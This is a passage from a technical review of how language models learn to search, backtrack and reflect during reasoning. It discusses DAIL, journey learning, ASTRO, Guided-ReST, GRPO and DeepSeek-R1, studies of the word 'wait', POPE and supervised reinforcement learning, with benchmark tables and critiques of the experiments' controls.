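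This did not work well with Qwen3, a reasoning model. The teacher kept referring to the solution despite the instructions, and its traces contained fewer self-corrections than the model normally makes. Mendes and colleagues think that strong guidance from the solution lets the model bypass its usual checking. They give no figure for the drop, but it directly supports the objection, because the same model searched less when it could see the answer.

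Having the student propose tokens is meant to restore the model's natural way of reasoning. Taken literally, though, the rule gives the student little influence, because the teacher can assign a probability of 0.8 or more to at most one token. The student can only confirm a token the teacher already strongly prefers, and the teacher writes the rest. Qwen3-8B still improved more after training on the jointly written texts than on texts the teacher wrote alone.

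The second stage trains the student with a loss that discourages jumps between known results. It needs a third copy of the model, the negative reference, which sees the problem and a bare list of intermediate results from the expert solution, plus the final answer if there is one. A simple pattern-matching program makes the list by picking out numbers and, for proofs, short expressions such as n + 1. Since this copy knows the results but not the arguments between them, it tends to leap from one result to the next. The loss is

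Σₜ [ KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ negative reference) ]

where KL measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, the sum runs over the tokens of the expanded solution, and γ is 0.1. Reducing this loss moves the student towards the copy that has the full argument and away from the copy that has only the results.

### What DAIL improved

The first training set consisted of 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023, with solutions from a community website. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve any of these problems in 32 attempts each. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved before and after training.

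| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

After training with DAIL, the model solved more problems on every test when given 128 attempts per problem (pass@128), including seven more of the 60 AIME problems. Its first attempts did not improve overall. DAIL therefore widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, which helps mainly when a program can pick out the correct attempt. Mendes and colleagues report pass@128 gains of up to 31% across all their models. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems changed pass@128 by less than two points on each test, because the model seldom reached an answer that earned a reward.

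Like rationalization, fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions made the model perform worse than it did before training. Both baselines used ordinary next-token training, so the loss might explain part of the difference. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 problems, training the student only to move towards the teacher raised pass@128 from 41% to 44%, and adding the negative reference raised it to 46%. Training the student to resemble the negative reference lowered it to 38%. These differences are only a few problems each, but their order fits the explanation that learning to jump between known results harms performance.

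For the reasoning models, Mendes and colleagues used 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, who coaches the American olympiad team. A program can't check such proofs by comparing answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't use them. After training, Qwen3 did about as well as before with half as many tokens. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the directness of expert solutions, which contain a lot of information in few words, leave out false starts, and may teach a model to avoid redundant or circular reasoning.

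The experiment can't establish this, because Mendes and colleagues cut off the training traces for the reasoning models after 256 tokens, to save computation and to keep the model from repeatedly going over the method. A full trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In 256, a trace can show how to start on a problem but has little room for a search. Training on such short texts might also shorten a model's output, regardless of who wrote them. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3 on excerpts of the same length from a much larger reasoning model, the results were similar to DAIL's. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, pass@128 was 55%, compared with 49% for DAIL. With a limit of 512, it was 15%, compared with 18%.

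DAIL also depends on the model being fairly good already. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved fewer than 1% of BeyondAIME problems on the first attempt, gained nothing.

These results are good evidence that a model can learn from expert solutions once it has filled in the skipped steps in familiar wording. They provide little evidence about whether anyone can reconstruct the missing search, because DAIL does little to reconstruct it.

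### Working backwards from good writing

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, applied the idea to stories, essays and other writing, where no program can tell whether an answer is correct. They looked for the thoughts that make an existing text as predictable as possible. Their measure was perplexity:

PPL(y | x, z) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

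Here x is the writing task, z the thoughts, and y the finished text of T tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A language model first writes a rough plan for the text. It then rewrites the plan one segment at a time while referring to the finished text, and the software keeps the version of each segment that gives the lowest perplexity. The perplexity never rises because the original segment is among the candidates.

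This criterion uses only the second factor in the formula for real searches, the chance that the thoughts lead to the text. A plan that gives away the ending of a story would score well, even if no writer would have started with it. The prompts forbid the model to copy from the text, which is meant to prevent this. The criterion also gives the model no reason to include dead ends, because an abandoned idea seldom makes the final text more predictable. The traces contain doubts because the prompts encourage phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait". Wang and colleagues also discarded traces that still showed hesitation in their last tenth, because these could teach a model to keep going over the same ideas.

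They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these traces, mixed with 17,000 existing examples, mostly from mathematics, programming and science. Other language models graded the fine-tuned model's writing.

| Training data | Story continuation and similar tasks | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.5 | 70.6 |
| First plans, without refinement | 84.5 | 65.7 |
| No encouragement to hesitate | 82.8 | 62.0 |
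| No writing traces | 73.7 | 57.7 |

GPT-4o scored 87.6 and 77.9 on the same tests. The last row of the table may overstate how useful the traces were, because removing them also removed the stories and essays that went with them. A fairer control would have trained the model on the same texts without the traces.

Encouraging hesitation helped more than refining the plans did. Du and colleagues found almost the opposite in mathematics, where deleting hesitation phrases from reasoning traces made little difference. In writing, these phrases may prompt the model to consider another idea, which can improve a story even if there was nothing wrong with the first. Success in writing is also weak evidence for success in mathematics, because reasoning seems to matter less for writing. *R2-Write* (2026) compared several reasoning models with versions that answer directly and found that reasoning improved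 creative writing much less than competition mathematics.

### Real dead ends joined to a correct solution

Developers can get more realistic wrong turns by letting a model make them. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, October 2024), a report on an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1, proposed a method called journey learning. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote several possible next steps at each point of a solution, so the attempts formed a tree. Another model, o1-mini, judged whether each step was right and explained why. A program then walked through the tree, sometimes following a wrong branch to its end before returning to the correct path, and added o1-mini's explanations to the wrong steps.

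Training on these raw records gave poor results, so the team had GPT-4o rewrite them as smooth prose while keeping every mistake and correction. The team then fine-tuned two versions of the model on 327 of these long texts and, for comparison, on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. On 500 MATH problems, one version scored 47.0% after training on the long texts and 38.6% after training on the direct solutions. The other scored 42.8% and 34.8%.

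In one printed answer, the trained model makes an arithmetic slip and gets a = −3.5. When this value later contradicts another equation, the model writes "Wait a second" and corrects it to −3. The model made this mistake itself, so at least some of what it learned carried over to its own errors.

Gains of about eight points from 327 texts are large, but the dead ends were not the only difference between the two sets. The long texts also contained o1-mini's explanations and GPT-4o's prose, and they gave the model more tokens to learn from. Direct solutions expanded by GPT-4o to the same length would have been a better comparison. The team soon found an easier source of long reasoning, a stronger model, which *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) recommends.

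In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and better controlled experiment at Meta. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and mostly explores the promising branches. At each point the search expanded, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote eight possible next steps and completed the solution 16 times from each. A step's value was the share of its completions that were correct.

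To turn a tree into a training text, the software chose one correct solution and up to two attempts that ended in different wrong answers. The text follows a wrong attempt to its end, returns to the last step it shares with the next attempt, and continues from there until it reaches the correct answer. Llama rewrote the steps as connected prose, but a script added the doubts. Before every return to an earlier step, it inserted the question "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?" and a statement of uncertainty. It inserted the same question after some correct steps, followed by a statement that the solution seemed right. Because the question appears in both cases, it doesn't indicate whether the solution is correct so far, and the model has to judge that after generating the question.

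Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on about 36,000 of these texts and then used reinforcement learning. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on the same number of direct solutions from the same trees, then used the same amount of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
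| None | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Direct solutions | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Solutions with backtracking | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Solutions with backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

The score of 13.3% is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues give 16.3% for the same model elsewhere. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on backtracking scored two to four points higher than the control on all three tests. This advantage is modest, since the control made at least 85% of the total gain on every test with no dead ends in its demonstrations. Scores and the number of backtracks rose together during reinforcement learning, with correlations above 0.8. This is weak evidence that backtracking caused the improvement, because almost any two quantities that increase during training would correlate.

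### Who decides to turn back

The wrong turns in journey learning and ASTRO are real, because a model took them without knowing where they led, but the decision to abandon them is artificial. ASTRO's software can identify which attempts failed and where they diverged from a correct one, so it can return to exactly the right place. The text explains the return with a scripted doubt instead of a mathematical reason. A trained model has to make the same decision without the answer, and Wolf and colleagues' theory suggests that much of the value of backtracking depends on finding the earliest wrong step. Journey learning at least includes o1-mini's reasons for rejecting a step, which a model could learn to work out for itself.

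In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (NeurIPS 2025), Moon, Park and Song tested something close to the objection. They started with a small Llama model that had learned to search from Stream of Search traces. The first steps of a correct solution, given as a hint, helped the model greatly, but it was unlikely to write the resulting traces unaided. So they worked the correct steps into its own search one at a time, a method they call Guided-ReST.

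Their example has the numbers 84, 2, 14 and 15 and the target 26. The known solution is 14 + 15 = 29, 2 × 29 = 58, 84 − 58 = 26. Guided-ReST builds a trace as follows:

1. The model searches by itself. It tries 84 ÷ 14 = 6, fails to reach the target from there, and moves on to other openings, such as 15 − 14 = 1.
2. The software picks one of these openings at random, say 15 − 14 = 1, replaces it with 14 + 15 = 29, and deletes everything after it.
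3. The model continues from 84, 2 and 29. It tries 84 ÷ 2 = 42 and then 42 − 29 = 13, which misses.
4. The software replaces one of the model's moves from 84, 2 and 29 with 2 × 29 = 58, and the process continues until the trace contains the whole solution.

The finished trace contains the failure of 84 ÷ 14, the return to the start, the correct first step, another failure, and so on. The model wrote most of it. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such traces and repeated the process several times. They compared this method, Guided-ReST, with ReST, which samples real searches and fine-tunes the model on those that reach the answer without help. Guided-ReST uses hindsight to write part of each search. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with new targets for Countdown.

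| Task | Method | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Original search traces | 53.2 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Countdown | ReST | 60.8 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Countdown | Guided-ReST | 61.0 | 90.3 | 96.8 |
| CodeContests | No extra training | 4.5 | 15.7 | 25.8 |
| CodeContests | ReST | 9.4 | 21.3 | 30.4 |
| CodeContests | Guided-ReST | 10.5 | 24.1 | 33.9 |
| CodeForces | No extra training | 5.5 | 17.2 | 27.7 |
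| CodeForces | ReST | 9.7 | 24.8 | 35.9 |
| CodeForces | Guided-ReST | 9.7 | 26.2 | 37.6 |

On Countdown, ReST and Guided-ReST did equally well with a single attempt. With 32 attempts, ReST was no better than the original model, while Guided-ReST solved nearly every puzzle. Hindsight did no visible harm here, and it probably helped by supplying successful traces for puzzles that the model could not solve alone, whereas ReST provides no training examples for those puzzles.

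On competitive programming problems from CodeContests and CodeForces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a program and then tried to repair it. Moon and colleagues treated each complete program as one step of the search. Guided-ReST's lead over ReST with 32 attempts was much smaller on these problems, at 3.5 percentage points on CodeContests and 1.7 on CodeForces. A Countdown player can recognise a dead end with a little arithmetic, so a trace can leave out the reason for turning back without losing much. In a long program or proof, finding the faulty step is a large part of the work, and a solution inserted from outside doesn't show how to find that step.

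## How reinforcement learning produces backtracking

A model can learn to search without any search traces in its training data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the whole text of a successful attempt more probable, not just its answer. If some successful attempts include checking a step or backtracking from a dead end, the model becomes more likely to do the same on later problems.

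### One update on the Countdown puzzle

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the puzzle with the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the target 38.

| Attempts | First operation | What follows | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2, then 40 − 2 = 38 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 3 × 10 = 30 | Misses, goes back to the start, finds the solution above | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | Misses and stops | 0 | −0.58 |
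| 3 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 40 − 6 = 34, misses and stops | 0 | −0.58 |

The weights follow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The weight of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Here they are 0.25 and 0.43. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

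Training makes every token in an attempt more or less probable according to the attempt's weight. Four attempts start with 3 × 10, and their weights cancel out, so this opening becomes neither more nor less likely. The same is true of 4 × 10. But after 3 × 10 misses, going back becomes more likely and stopping less likely. After 4 × 10, the model becomes more likely to try 6 ÷ 3 and less likely to try 40 − 6.

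Trying 6 ÷ 3 helps with few other puzzles, but going back after a miss helps with almost all of them. Over thousands of puzzles, the updates that favour going back should therefore add up, while many of those that favour particular operations cancel out. But training can encourage going back only if the model already does it occasionally. If all eight attempts had stopped at their first miss, this update could not have made going back more likely.

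### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. DeepSeek prompted it to reason before answering but didn't specify how to reason. DeepSeek named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

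Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek counted only the most frequent of 16 answers. Its responses grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. The responses also came to include more reflection and more alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them.

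DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and printed an example. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again by squaring both sides as before. The printed text ends before the answer, so the example doesn't show whether reconsidering helped.

DeepSeek deliberately avoided human demonstrations. It argued that they are hard to collect at scale, introduce human biases, and limit a model to what its human examples achieve, even though better ways of reasoning might not resemble human ones. This objection is broader than the complaint about polished solutions because it also applies to a complete and honest record of human search.

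However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore started with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. It then used reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

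In January 2025, DeepSeek said that reinforcement learning gave rise to reflection and similar behaviours, a claim quoted in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). The later version, published in Nature in September 2025 according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, still describes self-reflection as emergent. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a pretrained model and could have learned to reflect from its pretraining text.

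### Why one model improved more than another

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the same reinforcement learning method to train two pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown puzzles. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

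The team used another language model to count four habits in the attempts: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen's score began to climb around step 30, as it checked and backtracked more. Later it mostly stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until something worked.

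To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning on a small number of Countdown examples, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display particular habits. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one filled with meaningless placeholder text, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help.

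Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, provided they displayed the habits. Du and colleagues likewise found that a model learned as much from QwQ's wrong traces as from its correct ones. In both cases, the model seems to have learned a way of working from the examples. After training on examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking, which were useful for Countdown, and reduced the other two.

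Gandhi and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to polished solutions, using ordinary mathematical text. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found little checking or backtracking. They then selected documents that did contain these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. A control version of Llama, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few of these habits, improved little.

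The two versions of Llama saw similar amounts of mathematics in the same format, so the habits are the most likely cause of the difference. Qin and colleagues' tiny Countdown models fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning improved the search of the model that already backtracked, but mostly made the other model more reliable on its first guess. However, Countdown particularly rewards trial and error, and other tasks may call for other habits.

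### Reflection in pretrained models

Pretrained models occasionally reflect without being asked. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) observed this in about 0.6% of cases on a set of MATH problems. At that rate, about three of the 512 attempts in one of DeepSeek's training steps would include some reflection. That is enough for reinforcement learning to make reflection more common if those attempts tend to succeed.

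A prompt can reveal more of this ability. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested partly trained versions of OLMo-2 by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter model had answered a programming question incorrectly. When given its own reasoning followed by "Wait," it wrote that it thought its answer was wrong. Pretraining text therefore can't consist entirely of polished solutions, or at least it teaches models something about what people write after noticing a mistake.

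*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Eighteen models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and had hardly ever used the word after pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy on MATH problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place.

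Models usually learned the word from training data. Of 14 models that did not use it before training on reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward. OLMo-3's developers released a model from every stage of training. After the main pretraining stage, the model used the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning without further demonstrations then raised it to about 12.

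Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with "Wait", and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The word's rate fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so the word evidently wasn't necessary for solving these problems.

These results are more about the word "wait" than about backtracking itself, since a model can backtrack without announcing it, as Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model did late in training. But the results do undermine the use of "wait" as evidence that reflection originated in reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an "aha moment" also report how often the original model used the word.

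Some developers now disclose that they train their models on reasoning data before reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues cite such disclosures for OLMo-3, MiMo and SmolLM3, whose pretrained versions all write "wait" between four and five times per 1,000 tokens. The Qwen3 report describes a pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic data, but it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. The pretrained versions of the newer Qwen3.5 models also write "wait". Outsiders can't compare the pretrained and final versions of Qwen3.8-27B or the leading commercial models because the developers haven't released the pretrained versions.

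### Whether reconsidering changes the answer

A model that writes "wait" and checks its work may just be confirming an answer it will keep anyway. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used a language model to mark every line that proposed an answer to the whole problem, then compared each proposed answer with the next.

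The answer stayed the same after more than 90% of the reflections. In most models, fewer than 2% of the reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning also seemed to improve mainly the first answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3.

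However, this method counts only what happens after the model proposes a complete answer. In the search trace for the Countdown puzzle, the solver abandons 3 × 10 and 40 − 6 before proposing any solution. Kang and colleagues would count both instances of backtracking as part of the first try. Their results show that final checks seldom change the answer, but not how much models gain from backtracking before they propose one.

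Kang and colleagues also tested whether models learn to correct their answers from examples of correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one reasoning trace that replaced a wrong answer with a right one and another that only confirmed a right answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.6% after fine-tuning on the corrections and 26.9% after fine-tuning on the confirmations. Its chance of following a wrong answer with a right one was about 5% in both cases.

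Extra checking in the demonstrations did improve models' first answers. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on traces cut off after six proposed answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on traces cut off after one, and nearly all of the gain came from this improvement. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because the later checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

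*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that answer questions about videos, where reinforcement learning improved reflection but not first answers. A short calculation suggests how both patterns could arise. Let a be the accuracy of first answers, ρ the share of wrong answers that reflection repairs, and δ the share of right answers that it spoils. The final accuracy is

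a + ρ(1 − a) − δa = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

If reflection corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, raising the accuracy of first answers by 10 points raises final accuracy by only 5. The better a model is at correcting its answers, the less it gains from getting them right at first. Reflection corrected few answers in the models that Kang and colleagues studied, so nearly all the reward depended on the first answer.

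*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning on school word problems and let the models continue. DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right final answer without correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered from 43% of the errors in these problems and 82% of those in harder ones. So a model can recover without writing a correction, and models differ greatly in how often they write one.

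*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much each written step influences the model's answer, and found that many steps that appear to check earlier work have little effect. But the word "wait" can signal a real error. When Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into OLMo-3's reasoning, the model wrote it soon afterwards in 74% of cases, compared with 25% when there was no error. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47% and 20%. The model had become better at noticing errors, but also somewhat more prone to false alarms.

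Some models backtrack without writing any steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favoured at each internal step as it worked on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest.

### Failed branches and accuracy

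Attempts in which a model writes that it is changing direction often end in wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and analysed over a million attempts at mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6% contained a clear change of strategy. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 14% of attempts with such a change and 33% of those without.

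Part of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on problems that are hard for them. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. Even in that comparison, an attempt may go badly for reasons unrelated to the change of strategy. These models had also gained only a few points from reinforcement learning, so their results may be weak evidence about a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

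When the researchers instead told the smallest model to reconsider its answer, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. So reconsidering can help, even though the model's spontaneous changes of strategy usually accompanied failure.

The association between self-correction and success also depends on whether an attempt has already gone wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found little association overall, but among attempts with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction recovered more often, by 39 percentage points. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME problems and found that correct attempts often included an isolated repair early on, while wrong ones more often had clusters of backtracking near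 the end.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured the share of reasoning steps in abandoned branches. They collected 16 attempts per question from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science. Among attempts at the same question, those with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often correct, in every model and both subjects. On AIME 2025, choosing the attempt with the smallest share from a set of 64 raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing one at random.

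They then removed failed branches from attempts that had ended in wrong answers and let the models continue from there. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer with the failed branch kept, replaced by a short summary, or removed.

| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Summarised | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
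| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows. Their comparison of keeping and removing a branch may exaggerate this effect, because they selected only attempts that had already gone wrong. Returning to an earlier point gives the model another chance, which might help even if the removed text had done no harm. A better control would remove an equally long passage that wasn't part of a failed branch.

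Comparing summaries with complete removal partly avoids this problem, since the model restarts from the same point in both cases and only the summary differs. A summary of the first failed branch lowered GPT-oss-120B's success rate by 7 points, while the difference for DeepSeek-R1 was only about 1 point. In Beresnev and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, by contrast, a short note on why a branch had failed helped the model. A record of a failure can therefore help a model avoid a bad idea or lead the model to return to it.

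These results don't show that a model would do better if it never backtracked. A high share of failed steps means the model explored many bad branches, and it could have done worse by staying on one of them. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) found that chains with wrong answers often branched too little or too much.

### Problems that no attempt solves

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each has a reward of 0, which equals the mean, so GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero, even one that came very close. If one of the 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of 3.87, so even one correct attempt can teach the model a great deal.

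If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 85% when p is 1% and 98% when p is 0.1%. DeepSeek went through its training problems only about 1.6 times, so the model would usually have learned nothing from a problem with a 0.1% chance of success unless practice on easier problems had first improved its chances.

*ReflectRL* (2026) addresses this by showing the model a good but unsuccessful attempt and asking it to work out a better solution. In one example, the model failed an arithmetic problem when it started from scratch but solved it after reading such an attempt. Human solutions can also help a model get its first success on a problem it can't yet solve alone.

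## Using finished solutions as evidence of the goal

A polished solution is a poor guide to searching, but it shows what a correct answer looks like and includes some of the intermediate results. For example, the three-line solution to the Countdown puzzle with the target 38 proves that a player who has reached 40, with 3 and 6 left, can still win. Developers can use this kind of information without training a model to write the same three lines.

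### Practising from partway through a solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning with answer checks teaches a model nothing about a problem when every attempt fails. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, give the model the opening of a known solution to such a problem and let it find the rest. POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, works as follows:

1. Before training, the model tries to finish the solution from several evenly spaced points.
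2. The software keeps the shortest opening from which at least one attempt succeeds. If none succeeds, it picks a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. A prompt shows the model the problem and the opening, and tells it to study the partial solution and complete it.
4. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without their openings, and earns a reward only for a correct final answer.

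DAIL rewrites expert solutions and trains the model on the result. POPE uses the opening of an expert solution only to help the model reach a correct answer, and never trains the model to write any part of that solution.

Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They compared POPE with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, and with two versions that started with SFT. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, on the first attempt unless stated otherwise.

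| Training | Hard problems | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on whole solutions first | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on openings with the model's own endings first | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The model was trained on the hard problems, so the first two columns measure how well it learned those problems. AIME and HMMT are fairer tests of general ability. On AIME, POPE beats ordinary reinforcement learning by about one problem out of 30.

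The openings mattered more when the training set also contained easy problems, as training sets usually do. With about 1,000 easy problems added, ordinary reinforcement learning solved 2.2% of the hard problems on the first attempt, while POPE solved 14.0%. Qu and colleagues blame the low score on ray interference, in which updates from problems the model can already solve hold back its progress on the others. After this training, both methods scored about 62% on AIME.

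Practice with an opening also helps when the opening is absent. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because the model learns to finish from a good intermediate position, and afterwards only has to get near such a position by itself. Backtracking helps, because a model that goes back to rework the opening also practises from positions closer to the start.

To test this explanation, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything in the opening. It then solved more problems when given an opening but fewer when not given one. So a polished solution seems to be useful partly because the model tends to go back, although the solution itself contains no backtracking.

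In one example, the task is to find the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions, and the opening proposes a sequence in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a small number x. After training, the model attempted the problem without the opening. It considered making the later terms very small compared with the earlier ones, but it didn't write down the sequence. It had apparently learned part of the idea without memorising the step.

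Starting with SFT had the opposite effect. When the model trained on whole solutions for several passes, it memorised them and its entropy fell. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with very low entropy makes nearly the same attempt every time and rarely discovers anything new. Stopping SFT early kept the entropy high, but the model could not then write reliably in either its own style or the style of the solutions.

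In the last row of the table, the model had written most of the training text itself. Entropy still collapsed and stayed low during reinforcement learning, and the model solved fewer hard problems than it did with POPE. Unfamiliar style can therefore explain only part of the harm.

POPE relaxes the near-optimality assumption considerably, requiring only that the opening can lead to a correct answer. An unhelpful opening earns no reward. But POPE needs answers that a program can check, and the opening may reveal the step that is hardest to find. In the windmill problem, the opening would probably include the line that splits the points equally, so the model would practise everything except thinking of that line.

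### Rewarding steps that resemble the expert's

A solution can also supply a reward for each step, which helps when a model never reaches the final answer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, turn a solution with N numbered steps into N − 1 exercises. In each one, the model reads the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. A program compares this step with the expert's and ignores the private reasoning. The reward is

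R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two texts and M is the total length of the passages that match. R runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts, and a step in the wrong format earns −1.

This reward measures how closely the model's step resembles the expert's, so a wrong step can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the expert's step is "40−2=38" and the program compares single characters. A model that writes "38=40−2" is right, but only "40−2" counts as a match, so M is 4, T is 14 and the reward is 0.57. A model that writes "40−2=39" is wrong but matches six characters and gets a reward of 0.86.

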